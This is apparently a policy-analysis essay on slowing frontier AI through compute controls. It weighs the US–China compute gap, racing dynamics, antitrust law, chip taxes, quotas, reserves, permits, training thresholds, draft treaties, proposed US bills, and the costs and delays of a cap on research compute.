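In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow frontier AI research without too much risk to its national security, because its main advantage over China is compute rather than a research lead of a few months. Parrack takes the safety case for slowing as given and assumes that companies continue to deploy AI during the slowdown.

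Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, a gap that export controls helped to create. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of the world's compute and China 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one. Wang puts the ratio at seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten.

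The advantage of a single company is smaller. Parrack puts a leading American developer's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. The extra compute lets the American company run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers, but research doesn't divide perfectly into parallel tasks, so the company does research only about 1.9 times as fast. This implies an elasticity of research speed with respect to compute of about 0.51, almost the same as Gan's illustrative value.

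On these numbers, the American company could match its rival's research speed with 29 percent of its own research compute. If it used twice as much compute as the rival, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43 percent left for safety research or customers. This assumes both companies have equally good models. A company with a better model has better AI researchers, so an American company whose model fell behind would lose part of its speed advantage.

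Compute also matters for deployment. With equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, in businesses or the military. Parrack raises this to 17 times as many if China devotes half its compute to research and the United States spends the same amount. Counting China's compute as 1 and America's as 9, that leaves China 0.5 for deployment and the United States 8.5. But this includes only one American research effort. If three American companies each spent 0.5 on research, the ratio would be 15.

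Parrack also suggests that slowing down might not delay progress much, because haste leads to setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. Preventing such setbacks could offset a short delay, but hardly a year-long one. Slowing down would also give companies time to protect their models from theft by China, which could quickly erase their lead.

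The analysis considers three ways the argument might fail. One is that China pools its compute and the United States can't. If Chinese companies were all the same size, four of them together would have more compute than one leading American developer. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the amount of compute China can concentrate in one company matters, not the national total. It judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and possibly to carry out runs several times larger. But it expected frontier models to need millions of chips by 2030 if the trend continued. Pooling therefore threatens the American lead in research more in the short run than in the long run. It doesn't reduce the American advantage in deployment, because China's total compute stays the same.

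Export controls might also fail. If China's compute doubled, the nine-to-one ratio would fall to 4.5 to one, and an American company's research advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3. This is a serious possibility, because Nanos and colleagues believe that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips reached China. An assessor should check whether an estimate of Chinese compute includes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

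The third possibility is that the United States loses its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project answers that American companies could speed up again if China were about to overtake them. That depends on noticing in time, which is easier when Chinese companies publish their models than it would be if the Chinese government ran a secret project.

### The case against any slowdown

Opponents of slowing down think a country that loses its lead in AI might never regain it. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, says the AI race is as consequential as the nuclear arms race and that falling behind in it is far more dangerous. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more. But better AI can be used to build better AI, so a country that fell behind would have worse tools for catching up, and the gap would grow. Thiessen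 quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who says that people should be as careful as possible but "cannot slow down".

Politicians in both parties share this concern. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer warning that a country behind in AI would "fall behind everywhere", including economically and militarily. The Republican senator Ted Cruz wants to beat China through innovation and opposes European-style regulation.

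Some people also want a lead for the sake of safety. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that a close race would force both sides to abandon caution, so every month of lead matters. Anthropic expects that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States first protects its compute advantage. These are good reasons to build a lead, but a lead makes AI safer only if the leading country is willing to use some of it to slow down.

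Whether a lost lead is permanent depends on how much research speeds up when models improve. If China got six months ahead but American companies still worked 1.9 times as fast because they had more compute, the American companies would catch up in about seven months. Brose's argument holds only if China's better models speed up its research enough to cancel that advantage. This becomes more plausible as AI does more of the research, so the argument applies more strongly to a control that takes effect late in AI development than to one that takes effect now.

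### Why rivals go further than either wants

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study why companies with this preference might continue anyway. Their model, which they say may also apply to countries, works as follows:

1. Two companies improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good.
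2. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.
3. Each advance by the leader could cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits. The danger disappears when both stop.
4. A company continues as long as advancing raises its profit by a larger percentage than the hazard.

In one of their examples, better technology raises profit at a rate of 30 percent a year. A company that advances while its rival stands still also wins customers, which at first adds another 50 percent a year. The hazard after t years is

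0.2 × e^(0.4t).

If both companies advance together, neither wins customers from the other, so they gain only the 30 percent. The best shared limit is a hazard of 0.3 a year. But a company acting alone against an equal rival finds it worthwhile to advance until the hazard reaches 0.8. Fudenberg and Koh prove that under competition the technology advances at most to that point, and at least to the point where a company would stop if its rival had never started.

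| | Years of progress | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Shared limit that is best for both companies | 1.0 | 22 percent |
| Competition, lower bound | 1.9 | 44 percent |
| Competition, upper bound | 3.5 | 78 percent |

A shared limit makes both companies better off, even by their own standards and without counting the harm to anyone else.

The upper bound assumes that each company sees immediately when the other stops. If the rival is slow to notice, the first company to stop loses ground in the meantime. In a second example, the hazard is constant at 1 a year, high enough that both companies would rather stop. If a company took more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival had stopped, both might race until disaster struck. The limit would be shorter if racing were less dangerous.

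Distrust does more damage. Suppose noticing takes two years on average, and each company suspects that its rival may never be willing to stop. If each puts the chance that its rival is willing below about 9 percent, neither ever stops. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may both stop at once or both race forever. Above 17 percent, endless racing becomes less likely. At 50 percent, the probability that two willing companies race forever is at most 4.4 percent.

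Better monitoring can backfire when trust is low. Suppose each company sees an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average delay in detecting that a rival has stopped drops below 2.3 years, both companies are tempted to wait for the other to stop first, so neither does. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months.

The model assumes that the danger comes from developing AI, not from using it. If AI systems already in use stay dangerous, the race ends if the hazard rises rapidly, but not if it is high and constant. The model also assumes that a company behind the leader adds no risk. Under that assumption, a pause by the United States would be safe until China caught up, but in reality a careless follower could cause a disaster with an AI system that the leader had handled safely.

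Fudenberg and Koh build on an older kind of model in which developers decide only once how much safety to give up for speed. They write that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn add market structure to it in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). A model with only one decision cannot show how companies react when they see a rival stop.

### Shared limits and antitrust law

The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing American companies alone can gain a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. But China would have to want the agreement, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that it will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's progress, to obtain limits on both sides. IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue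 on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them, which a treaty could build on.

American companies face a legal obstacle to agreeing on a limit among themselves. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products could qualify. A good motive may not make such a promise legal. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, but the Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be unreasonable.

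This rule has a sound economic purpose, because companies could use a safety agreement to avoid the expense of competing. Each company can more safely slow down on its own, and antitrust law generally lets them lobby together for a law that binds them all. Such a law would also cover companies that would have refused to sign a private agreement.

### Testing whether a rival changes the answer

An assessor can include rivals by calculating

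B − C − p × V.

The control stops being worthwhile when p, the amount by which it raises the chance of losing the lead, exceeds (B − C)/V. Here B is the value of the harm avoided if rivals do not slow down, C is the immediate cost plus the delay cost, and V is the cost of losing the lead. If the control raises the chance of losing the lead from 10 to 15 percent, p is 5 percentage points.

Suppose a control would lower each American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points if China joined, but by only 0.05 points if it did not. At $10 million a life, the benefit, B, would fall from $3.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion without China. If the control costs $0.7 trillion, that leaves a net benefit of $1 trillion to weigh against the chance of losing the lead.

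V is harder to estimate. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a lead is in, how large it is, how long it lasts, and why it should matter more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. The table, based on American GDP of $34 trillion and a discount rate of 3 percent, shows how much the answers matter.

| What losing the lead would cost | V | The control fails if p is above |
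|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of GDP for one year | $0.34 trillion | never fails |
| 1 percent of GDP for ten years | $2.9 trillion | 34 percent |
| 10 percent of GDP for ten years | $29 trillion | 3.4 percent |
| 10 percent of GDP forever | $113 trillion | 0.9 percent |

V should also include military danger. If losing the lead raised each American's risk of death by one percentage point, that alone would add $34 trillion to V.

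The estimates of how long the lead would last can help an assessor choose p. Suppose the control holds American research to 71 percent of its normal speed for three years. China draws level after 21 months if it keeps its present speed, but does not overtake if it depends on copying. An assessor who sees a 30 percent chance that China keeps its speed, and an 80 percent chance that the government would notice and lift the control in time, gets a p of 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. The control then passes the test in the first two rows and fails in the last two. If the control ended after one year, China would not draw level in either case, and p would be close to zero.

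The value of p can even be negative. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing research while rapidly improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead, because China would have less chance to steal the strongest models. An assessor who accepts this should count the larger lead as a benefit of the control, but only if the control comes with the security work.

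## Choosing the form of control

Controls that prevent the same harm can differ greatly in cost. Suppose a strict rule lowers each American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points and costs $700 billion, while a narrower rule lowers it by 0.05 points and costs $200 billion. The narrower rule costs less per unit of risk removed, but the strict rule's additional protection costs $500 billion and is worth $1.7 trillion at $10 million a life. An assessor should find the cheapest way to reach each level of protection, then ask whether the next level is worth the extra money.

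### A tax or a quota

A government could reduce compute by taxing chips or by limiting how many chips companies may make. If officials knew exactly how much users valued compute, either method could give the same result. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which method does less damage when officials don't know.

In the earlier illustrative market, supplying a chip-hour costs $2.50. Suppose each chip-hour also does $0.50 of harm to other people. The best amount of use is then 9 billion chip-hours a year, and the government can reach it with a tax of $0.50 per chip-hour or a quota of 9 billion. If demand turns out to be stronger than officials expected, so that every chip-hour is worth $0.50 more to its user, use rises to 10 billion chip-hours under the tax but stays at 9 billion under the quota. The table shows how much value each method loses compared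 with the best possible amount of use.

| Harm from an extra chip-hour | Best amount of use | Loss under the tax | Loss under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $0.50 | 10 billion | nothing | $0.25 billion |
| $0.50 at 9 billion, rising by $2 for each further billion | 9.2 billion | $0.80 billion | $0.05 billion |

When demand and harm both follow straight lines, the average advantage of a tax over a quota is

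σ²(c − h) / 2c².

Here c is how fast the value of an extra chip-hour falls as use grows, h is how fast its harm rises, and σ² is the variance of the error in officials' estimate of demand. A tax is better than a quota if c is larger than h, and worse if c is smaller.

For greenhouse gas emissions, the rule favours a tax because each extra tonne does about as much harm as the last. Catastrophic risk is harder to classify. If danger rises sharply above some amount of compute, a quota is safer. But chips last for years, so each year's production is only part of the total stock, and the harm from an extra chip varies less across one year's production than across the whole stock. This favours a tax, though less strongly when the stock is doubling every year, because half of all chips are then new.

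A quota also has an advantage if demand for compute rises unexpectedly because AI has become more capable, since greater capability could make AI more dangerous too. If the harm per chip-hour in the example rose by the same $0.50 as demand, the quota of 9 billion chip-hours would still be the best amount, while the tax would cause a loss of $0.25 billion.

A tax may also fail to reduce compute during a shortage. When buyers are waiting a year for chips, a small tax shortens the queue or cuts the chipmaker's profit, but factories still sell everything they can make. The tax reduces supply only later, if lower profits discourage chipmakers from expanding.

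The two methods also differ in who receives the extra money users pay, which is $4.5 billion in the example when demand is as expected. The government receives it under a tax, but the sellers keep it under a quota unless the government auctions the right to produce.

### Chip quotas and a compute reserve

In their 2024 survey, Sastry and colleagues considered a yearly limit on chip production and called it crude. Such a limit would raise the price of compute and do the most harm to users who already struggle to pay for it. It would also discourage the investment in chip plants that many governments are trying to encourage. If a government later decided that more compute was safe, new plants could take years to build.

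They also expected chipmakers to lose profits and keep opposing the quota. Sellers gain in the example above because competition had kept them from earning anything beyond their costs. A chipmaker with few rivals, however, can already restrict its output to keep prices high, so a further cut would probably reduce its profits.

A quota also doesn't let the government choose who gets the chips, though higher prices will exclude some buyers. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to slow frontier research. Suppose frontier developers use 45 percent of all compute and outbid everyone else to keep it. A 10 percent cut in the total would then take about 18 percent of everyone else's compute and leave frontier research untouched.

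As an alternative, Sastry and colleagues describe a *compute reserve*. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, so chipmakers would still have a reason to build plants. The reserve could then sell or lease the chips at whatever pace it judged safe and refuse large orders from buyers it had not vetted. In one version, it reviews the evidence every six months. If AI seems to be advancing too quickly, it fills only half of each order and keeps the rest until at least the next review.

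The reserve could slow the growth of compute, but it would not affect chips already in use or research on algorithms. It would also be expensive. At Nvidia's latest rate of sales, holding back half of six months' orders would tie up about $116 billion. Chips lose value as better ones appear. If the stored chips lost 15 percent of their value in six months, the government would lose about $17 billion, not counting interest.

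The government could recover some of this by letting people use the stored chips for graphics or low-risk AI, but someone would then have to check what they were used for. The reserve would probably push up chip prices by adding to demand, although such a large buyer might negotiate a discount. Sastry and colleagues also worry about the power it would give officials over a whole field of technology. They compare it with oil reserves and central banks, but leave open whether anyone should have this power over AI.

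### Tradable permits

Under a system of tradable permits, companies that can cut back cheaply sell permits to those that can't. If the government fixes the total number of permits, the least valuable uses stop first, as they do when prices ration compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a system for AI, but to reduce emissions and help universities and smaller companies compete rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

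Their permits cover only inference, because they fear that a limit on all compute would damage research. Each year a public body gives every large company free permits for an amount of power equal to

O × B × C,

where O is the company's output in operations, B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is an adjustment that is normally 1. The permits are free so that companies have less reason to move abroad.

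Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation. One uses 0.8 units of power per unit of computation and the other uses 1.2. If the benchmark is 0.9, each company gets 90 permits, each covering one unit of power. The efficient company needs 80 and can sell 10. The other needs 120, so even after buying those 10 it must compute less or become more efficient.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their model use less compute under this system. Without permits, a company chooses the amount of compute x that maximises

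−x^(−k) − ax,

where a is the cost of an operation and k describes how performance improves with more compute. The best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If permits trade at a price b, each operation costs the company a further b, because it must buy a permit or give up the chance to sell one. Replacing a with a + b in the formula gives a smaller x. For example, if k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, use falls from 10 to about 7.1.

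The proof assumes a positive permit price and does not show that the market would produce one. Suppose two identical companies each hold enough permits for 10 units of compute. At a price of 0.01, both would use 7.1 units and try to sell their spare permits, but neither would want to buy. The price would fall to zero, and both would go back to using 10 units. The theorem shows only that companies use less compute when it costs more, and a tax would have the same effect.

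The paper also finds that a company with enough permits can be better off than before. But its gain comes from selling permits to other companies, so the whole industry can't gain this way. Because a company that performs more operations can receive more permits later, the formula doesn't fix total compute.

For an assessor concerned about catastrophic risk, the bigger problem is that the permits exclude training. Because the permits make it more expensive to serve customers, they give companies a reason to move chips into capability research. Permits for training would avoid this, but they would need a limit on how many one company could hold. Unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same harm whoever emits it, compute may be more dangerous when one developer has a lot of it.

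A tax on electricity would be a simpler way to reduce emissions. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, though they object that it would penalise those that use clean energy. The tax on an H100 drawing 1.25 kilowatts would be 6.5 cents an hour, or 2.6 percent of the $2.50 hourly price in the example. At an elasticity of −0.5, compute use would fall by about 1.3 percent.

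They also suggest a deposit that a developer gets back, with interest, if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. This would give developers a direct reason to avoid moderate harm, but no company could pay a deposit large enough to cover a catastrophe.

### Training thresholds

A training threshold leaves most users of compute alone and imposes duties on the developers of the largest models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

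A 2025 US Senate bill also uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The Energy Department would test models above that threshold for dangerous behaviour, and developers who did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

These thresholds apply to few developers because reaching them is expensive. At 30 percent of its maximum speed, an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 9.4 million chip-hours and costs about $23 million at $2.50 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $230 million. Some very capable models fall below both thresholds. MIRI researchers estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that nearly matched the best American ones in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

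Complying with a reporting rule costs little compared with a $23 million training run. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that companies in the EU spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the AI Act, not counting certification. That estimate covers the Act in general, and the duties that apply above 10²⁵ FLOP probably cost more. But even ten times as much would add only 1.5 percent to the cost of the run.

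Waiting for permission can cost far more. If a model would add $1 billion a year to users' surplus, each month of delay costs them about $83 million. An assessor should therefore first check whether developers must wait for an official's approval, and for how long.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As companies buy more compute, it covers more models, including ordinary ones that pose little danger by the standards of the time. Epoch AI's projections suggest that this could happen within a few years. Better algorithms also let developers build stronger models below the threshold, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that once needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP will need about 10²⁶ two years later and can fall below the threshold.

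How a regulator should adjust a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover only the strongest current models has to rise as training runs grow. One meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, so it will affect more developers each year. A single threshold used for both purposes will eventually fail at one of them.

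Someone also needs the authority to change the number. According to Congress Docket, the Senate bill lets the Energy Department propose a different definition of an advanced system, but Congress has to approve it. That protects companies from sudden changes but could leave an outdated definition in place for years.

### Narrower limits

A government that mainly fears very large training runs could limit how many chips can work together. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that exchange data at full speed within an approved group but only very slowly with chips outside it. Customers could still buy as many chips as they liked. A group of 1,000 H100s would need almost eleven years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

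This approach could preserve most present uses of compute, because serving a customer takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. But it would restrict any scientific simulation that needs many chips working closely together. Nobody has shown that such a limit would be hard to remove, and the extra circuits could create new security weaknesses. The limit would apply only to new chips. Because developers could still run thousands of smaller experiments, it would delay very large models more than it would slow research on algorithms.

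Checks on cloud customers can apply only above an amount of compute that few of them rent. A Senate bill from the previous Congress, published by GovInfo, defined a "covered data center" as one with a maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The November 2026 export rule set its limit for foreign users at roughly 760 H100s. Renting 760 H100s for a year costs about $17 million at $2.50 an hour, so a check costing $10,000 would add less than 0.1 percent to that. The check would have to count a customer's rentals across all providers, because customers could otherwise avoid it by splitting their orders.

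Exempting narrow scientific models can preserve a lot of value at little risk. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins can't do AI research or break into computers. But some narrow models pose other dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, because such models might help someone design a pathogen. An exemption should therefore depend on what a model can do. Checking this will take some time, but it will delay a harmless medical model far less than applying the rules for frontier models would.

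A control also needs a way to end. Suppose it costs $290 billion a year, has a 30 percent chance of proving useless after one year, and would take another three years to repeal. The expected waste is 0.3 × 3 × $290 billion, or about $260 billion. An automatic expiry date would avoid this waste, because the control would end unless lawmakers renewed it.

But a fixed expiry date can also be dangerous. Lawmakers might fail to renew a useful control in time, and companies that knew the date could stockpile chips for large training runs the day after the control ended. One compromise is to let a regulator loosen or tighten the limit at scheduled reviews, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit would, but have the regulator's authority expire at a more distant date unless lawmakers renew it.

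### The strictest proposals

MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China and set these limits:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site.
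- Nobody may do research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

At $2.50 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.3 million and one of 10²² costs about $23,000. Many university groups would therefore need approval for their work. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² operations in 24 days but would need almost seven years for 10²⁴. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore makes a secret run large enough to be banned very slow, but it doesn't stop smaller runs that lack the required approval.

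The researchers think even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because setting a limit too high could be disastrous. The halt might last for decades. They acknowledge that it would give up beneficial AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and expose some secrets to inspectors. They also acknowledge that it would create some risk of authoritarian control, but they think AI development now creates more.

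People could keep using existing models, so most of the cost would come from delay. Suppose the treaty delayed all of AI's economic benefits by 20 years. At a 3 percent discount rate, the United States would lose about $4.4 trillion if AI adds 1 percent to GDP, or $44 trillion if it adds 10 percent. The loss would be smaller if existing models can provide some of the benefits, and larger if AI would cause explosive growth or greatly extend people's lives.

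At a value of $10 million per life, the treaty would have to lower each American's risk of death by 0.13 percentage points to justify the smaller loss, or by 1.3 points to justify the larger one. Someone who accepts the 10 percent risk could easily justify either loss, but someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 could justify only the smaller one. The case for the treaty also depends on whether people use the time to make AI safer.

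In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

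The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

Sanders justified the bill by warning of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He argued that companies that admit they are losing control of AI should not make it more advanced. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

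The bill's ban on "precursor" traits may reach much further than its sponsors suggest. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate such research.

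Reason's argument is persuasive if the clause is read literally. If a regulator read it that way, the bill would withdraw models that people already use, which the MIRI treaty would not do. American consumers value generative AI tools at $183 billion a year, and they could lose much of that value. A clause that let people keep using existing models would avoid most of this immediate cost while still pausing new ones.

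*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) says the bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress. Some employees of leading AI companies support it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

In March, Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate to stop the construction of data centres. The bill would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts (enough for about 16,000 H100s) that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. It would also stop upgrades, so owners might be unable to replace old chips with more efficient ones.

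The bill justifies the moratorium with warnings about extinction, surveillance, job losses and electricity use. The moratorium would end only after Congress passes laws that require safety reviews of AI products, prevent job displacement, share AI companies' wealth with the public, and protect communities and the environment from new data centres. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The ban could therefore continue even after Congress was satisfied that AI was safe, if it had not yet passed the laws on jobs or sharing wealth.

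A moratorium is a poor way to slow frontier research because companies could move their existing chips from serving customers to research. A cap on research compute would instead free chips for customers. If one state or county adopted a moratorium alone, developers could build elsewhere. The national bill is meant to keep them from building abroad by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would spread the cost to users in those countries.

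### Who pays

The group that pays for a control is often different from the one that creates the risk.

| Control | Who is likely to lose most | Who may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tax | Chip buyers, or chipmakers during a shortage | Taxpayers |
| Chip quota | Universities and other buyers on fixed budgets | Owners of existing chips |
| Compute reserve | Taxpayers and buyers whose orders have to wait | Chipmakers, because the reserve adds to demand |
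| Tradable inference permits | Companies that use a lot of power per operation | More efficient companies |
| Training threshold | Developers just above the line | Developers just below it |
| Limit on linking chips | Frontier developers and some scientific users | Small users, if the alternative is a quota |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Frontier developers and people waiting for better AI | Countries that are behind in AI |
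| Superintelligence ban | American developers and possibly users of current models | Foreign developers who do not face a similar ban |
| Data-centre moratorium | New cloud companies and growing businesses | Owners of existing data centres |

Companies that already own a lot of compute may profit from a limit on new supply. If a quota raises the rental price of a chip from $2.50 to $3.00 an hour, a company that rents out a million chips all year earns an extra $4.4 billion. A new competitor has to pay the higher price. An assessor should therefore be careful when an established company supports a control, though its support doesn't prove that the control is a bad idea.

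Universities lose from this transfer. A laboratory with $1 million to spend can buy 400,000 chip-hours at $2.50 but only about 333,000 at $3.00. Its compute falls by 17 percent, while total use in the market falls by only 10 percent. Some of the lost research would have produced knowledge that anyone could use, so society loses more than the laboratory's budget reflects.

Fixed compliance costs also burden small companies more. A $35,000 charge is trivial for a developer with billions in revenue but takes 7 percent of a start-up's $500,000 budget. A training threshold avoids this burden if it exempts small developers completely. A charter requirement could be harder on them, because they are less able than large companies to support a legal department while they wait for approval.

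Bornstein and Bedi expect their permits to help small companies, which could sell any they don't need. But large companies may be the ones with permits to sell. The paper notes that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. A start-up that runs older chips may struggle to match that.

Poorer countries have few large data centres and mostly rent compute from abroad. Sastry and colleagues warn that rules which deny chips to countries with weak enforcement will exclude many of the poorest, because poor countries often have weak governments. They suggest reserving some existing capacity for these countries at a subsidised price, since building data centres there would take years and require reliable power, water and skilled staff.

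A government that taxes chips or auctions a quota can use the revenue to reduce many of these losses. In the example, it could use part of the $4.5 billion to protect universities' budgets. Sastry and colleagues note that many economists prefer giving people cash rather than a particular good, because recipients can then decide what they need most. A laboratory, for example, might benefit more from another researcher than from another thousand chip-hours.

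## A worked assessment of a cap on research compute

In November 2026 Larsen and Dean, of the AI Futures Project, proposed that leading AI companies limit the share of their compute that goes to capability research. They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 percent | 19 percent |
| Serving customers | 19 percent | 51 percent |
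| Serving customers, with the results reused for training | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| Checking for misuse | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Research that does not make models stronger | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent | 7 percent |

They estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) by a year. They think that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to agree on something more lasting. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

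The cap covers experiments as well as training runs. Lifland argues that delaying only training runs would create an overhang of unused algorithms, which rivals could also steal.

### What present users gain

Most compute controls take something away from present users. This cap would instead give the customers in the example 2.7 times as much compute, so nearly all of its cost comes from delay.

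The size of the gain depends on how quickly the value of extra compute falls as more is added. Gan assumes that the value of customer services rises with the square root of compute, so 2.7 times the compute is worth 1.6 times as much. If demand instead followed the straight line used in the earlier illustrative market, customers would use only 50% more compute even if it were free. The value they get from it would rise by 12.5%, and most of the freed chips would stand idle.

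American consumers get about $183 billion a year in value from generative AI. Applying the two results to that figure gives a gain of $23 billion to $117 billion a year. This estimate is rough because it leaves out business customers and assumes that the capped companies serve every consumer. Some chips may also be hard to move to other uses. Gan cites a warning in Anthropic's share filing that the company may hold infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

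The companies would object to the cap. Gan infers that Anthropic values research compute more than the revenue it could earn by selling that compute, since it keeps using chips for research while customers are short of capacity. Part of that value is an advantage over competitors, which largely cancels out if the cap limits them all. The rest comes from better models, and an assessor should count it only once, as part of the delay cost.

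### How long the delay would last

If the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute is one half, cutting research's share of compute from 64 to 19 percent slows research to √(19/64), or about 54 percent, of its original speed. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.45, which gives 58 percent.

Because total compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, the last stage of AI development then takes 25.5 months instead of 18, a delay of 7.5 months. A 15 percent cap would delay it by about nine months.

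As with any one-off cut, the delay can't exceed the time that research compute takes to grow back, which is 10.5 months in the example and 12.6 months under a 15 percent cap. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is therefore close to the maximum at this growth rate. If compute doubled only once a year, the maximum would be twice as long.

The elasticity has less effect on the delay than on the speed. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 lengthens the delay in the example from 5.4 to 9.7 months. A value near 1 becomes more plausible as AI systems do more of the research, because those systems run on the same capped compute.

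By the earlier estimates, a full year's delay costs the United States $0.29 trillion if AI adds 1 percent to GDP over ten years, and $2.9 trillion if it adds 10 percent. Both figures are probably too high for this cap, because people could still use existing models and would have more compute to run them. But an assessor who expects an intelligence explosion should also consider explosive economic growth, which would raise the cost of a year's delay to about $76 trillion.

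### Should safety compute come from customers or research?

A cap frees compute but doesn't by itself determine how much of it goes to safety research. Gan's paper asks where extra safety compute should come from. The company in the model starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits:

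- No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late.
- Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months of development, which is about 2.1 months of average service.

Only compute taken from capability research delays later models. Each percentage point adds about 0.11 months, and halving the research share adds 4.1 months.

The delay gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives. Moving compute to safety work from capability research therefore removes 25 percent more hazard than moving the same amount from customers. But customers also wait longer for the compute that the company can give them once its research is finished.

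The share of the company's compute that customers can use after the last milestone determines which source of safety compute, customers or research, removes more hazard per unit of lost service. If customers can use 95 percent, each unit of lost service removes 0.084 of total hazard when the safety compute comes from customers and 0.062 when it comes from research. If they can use only 45 percent, the figure for research rises to 0.111. The two sources are equal at 63.5 percent.

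Gan makes this comparison at a point where customers have already given up enough compute to reduce their share to 35.2 percent. If their share later rises to c, the value of their services rises by a factor of

√(c/0.352).

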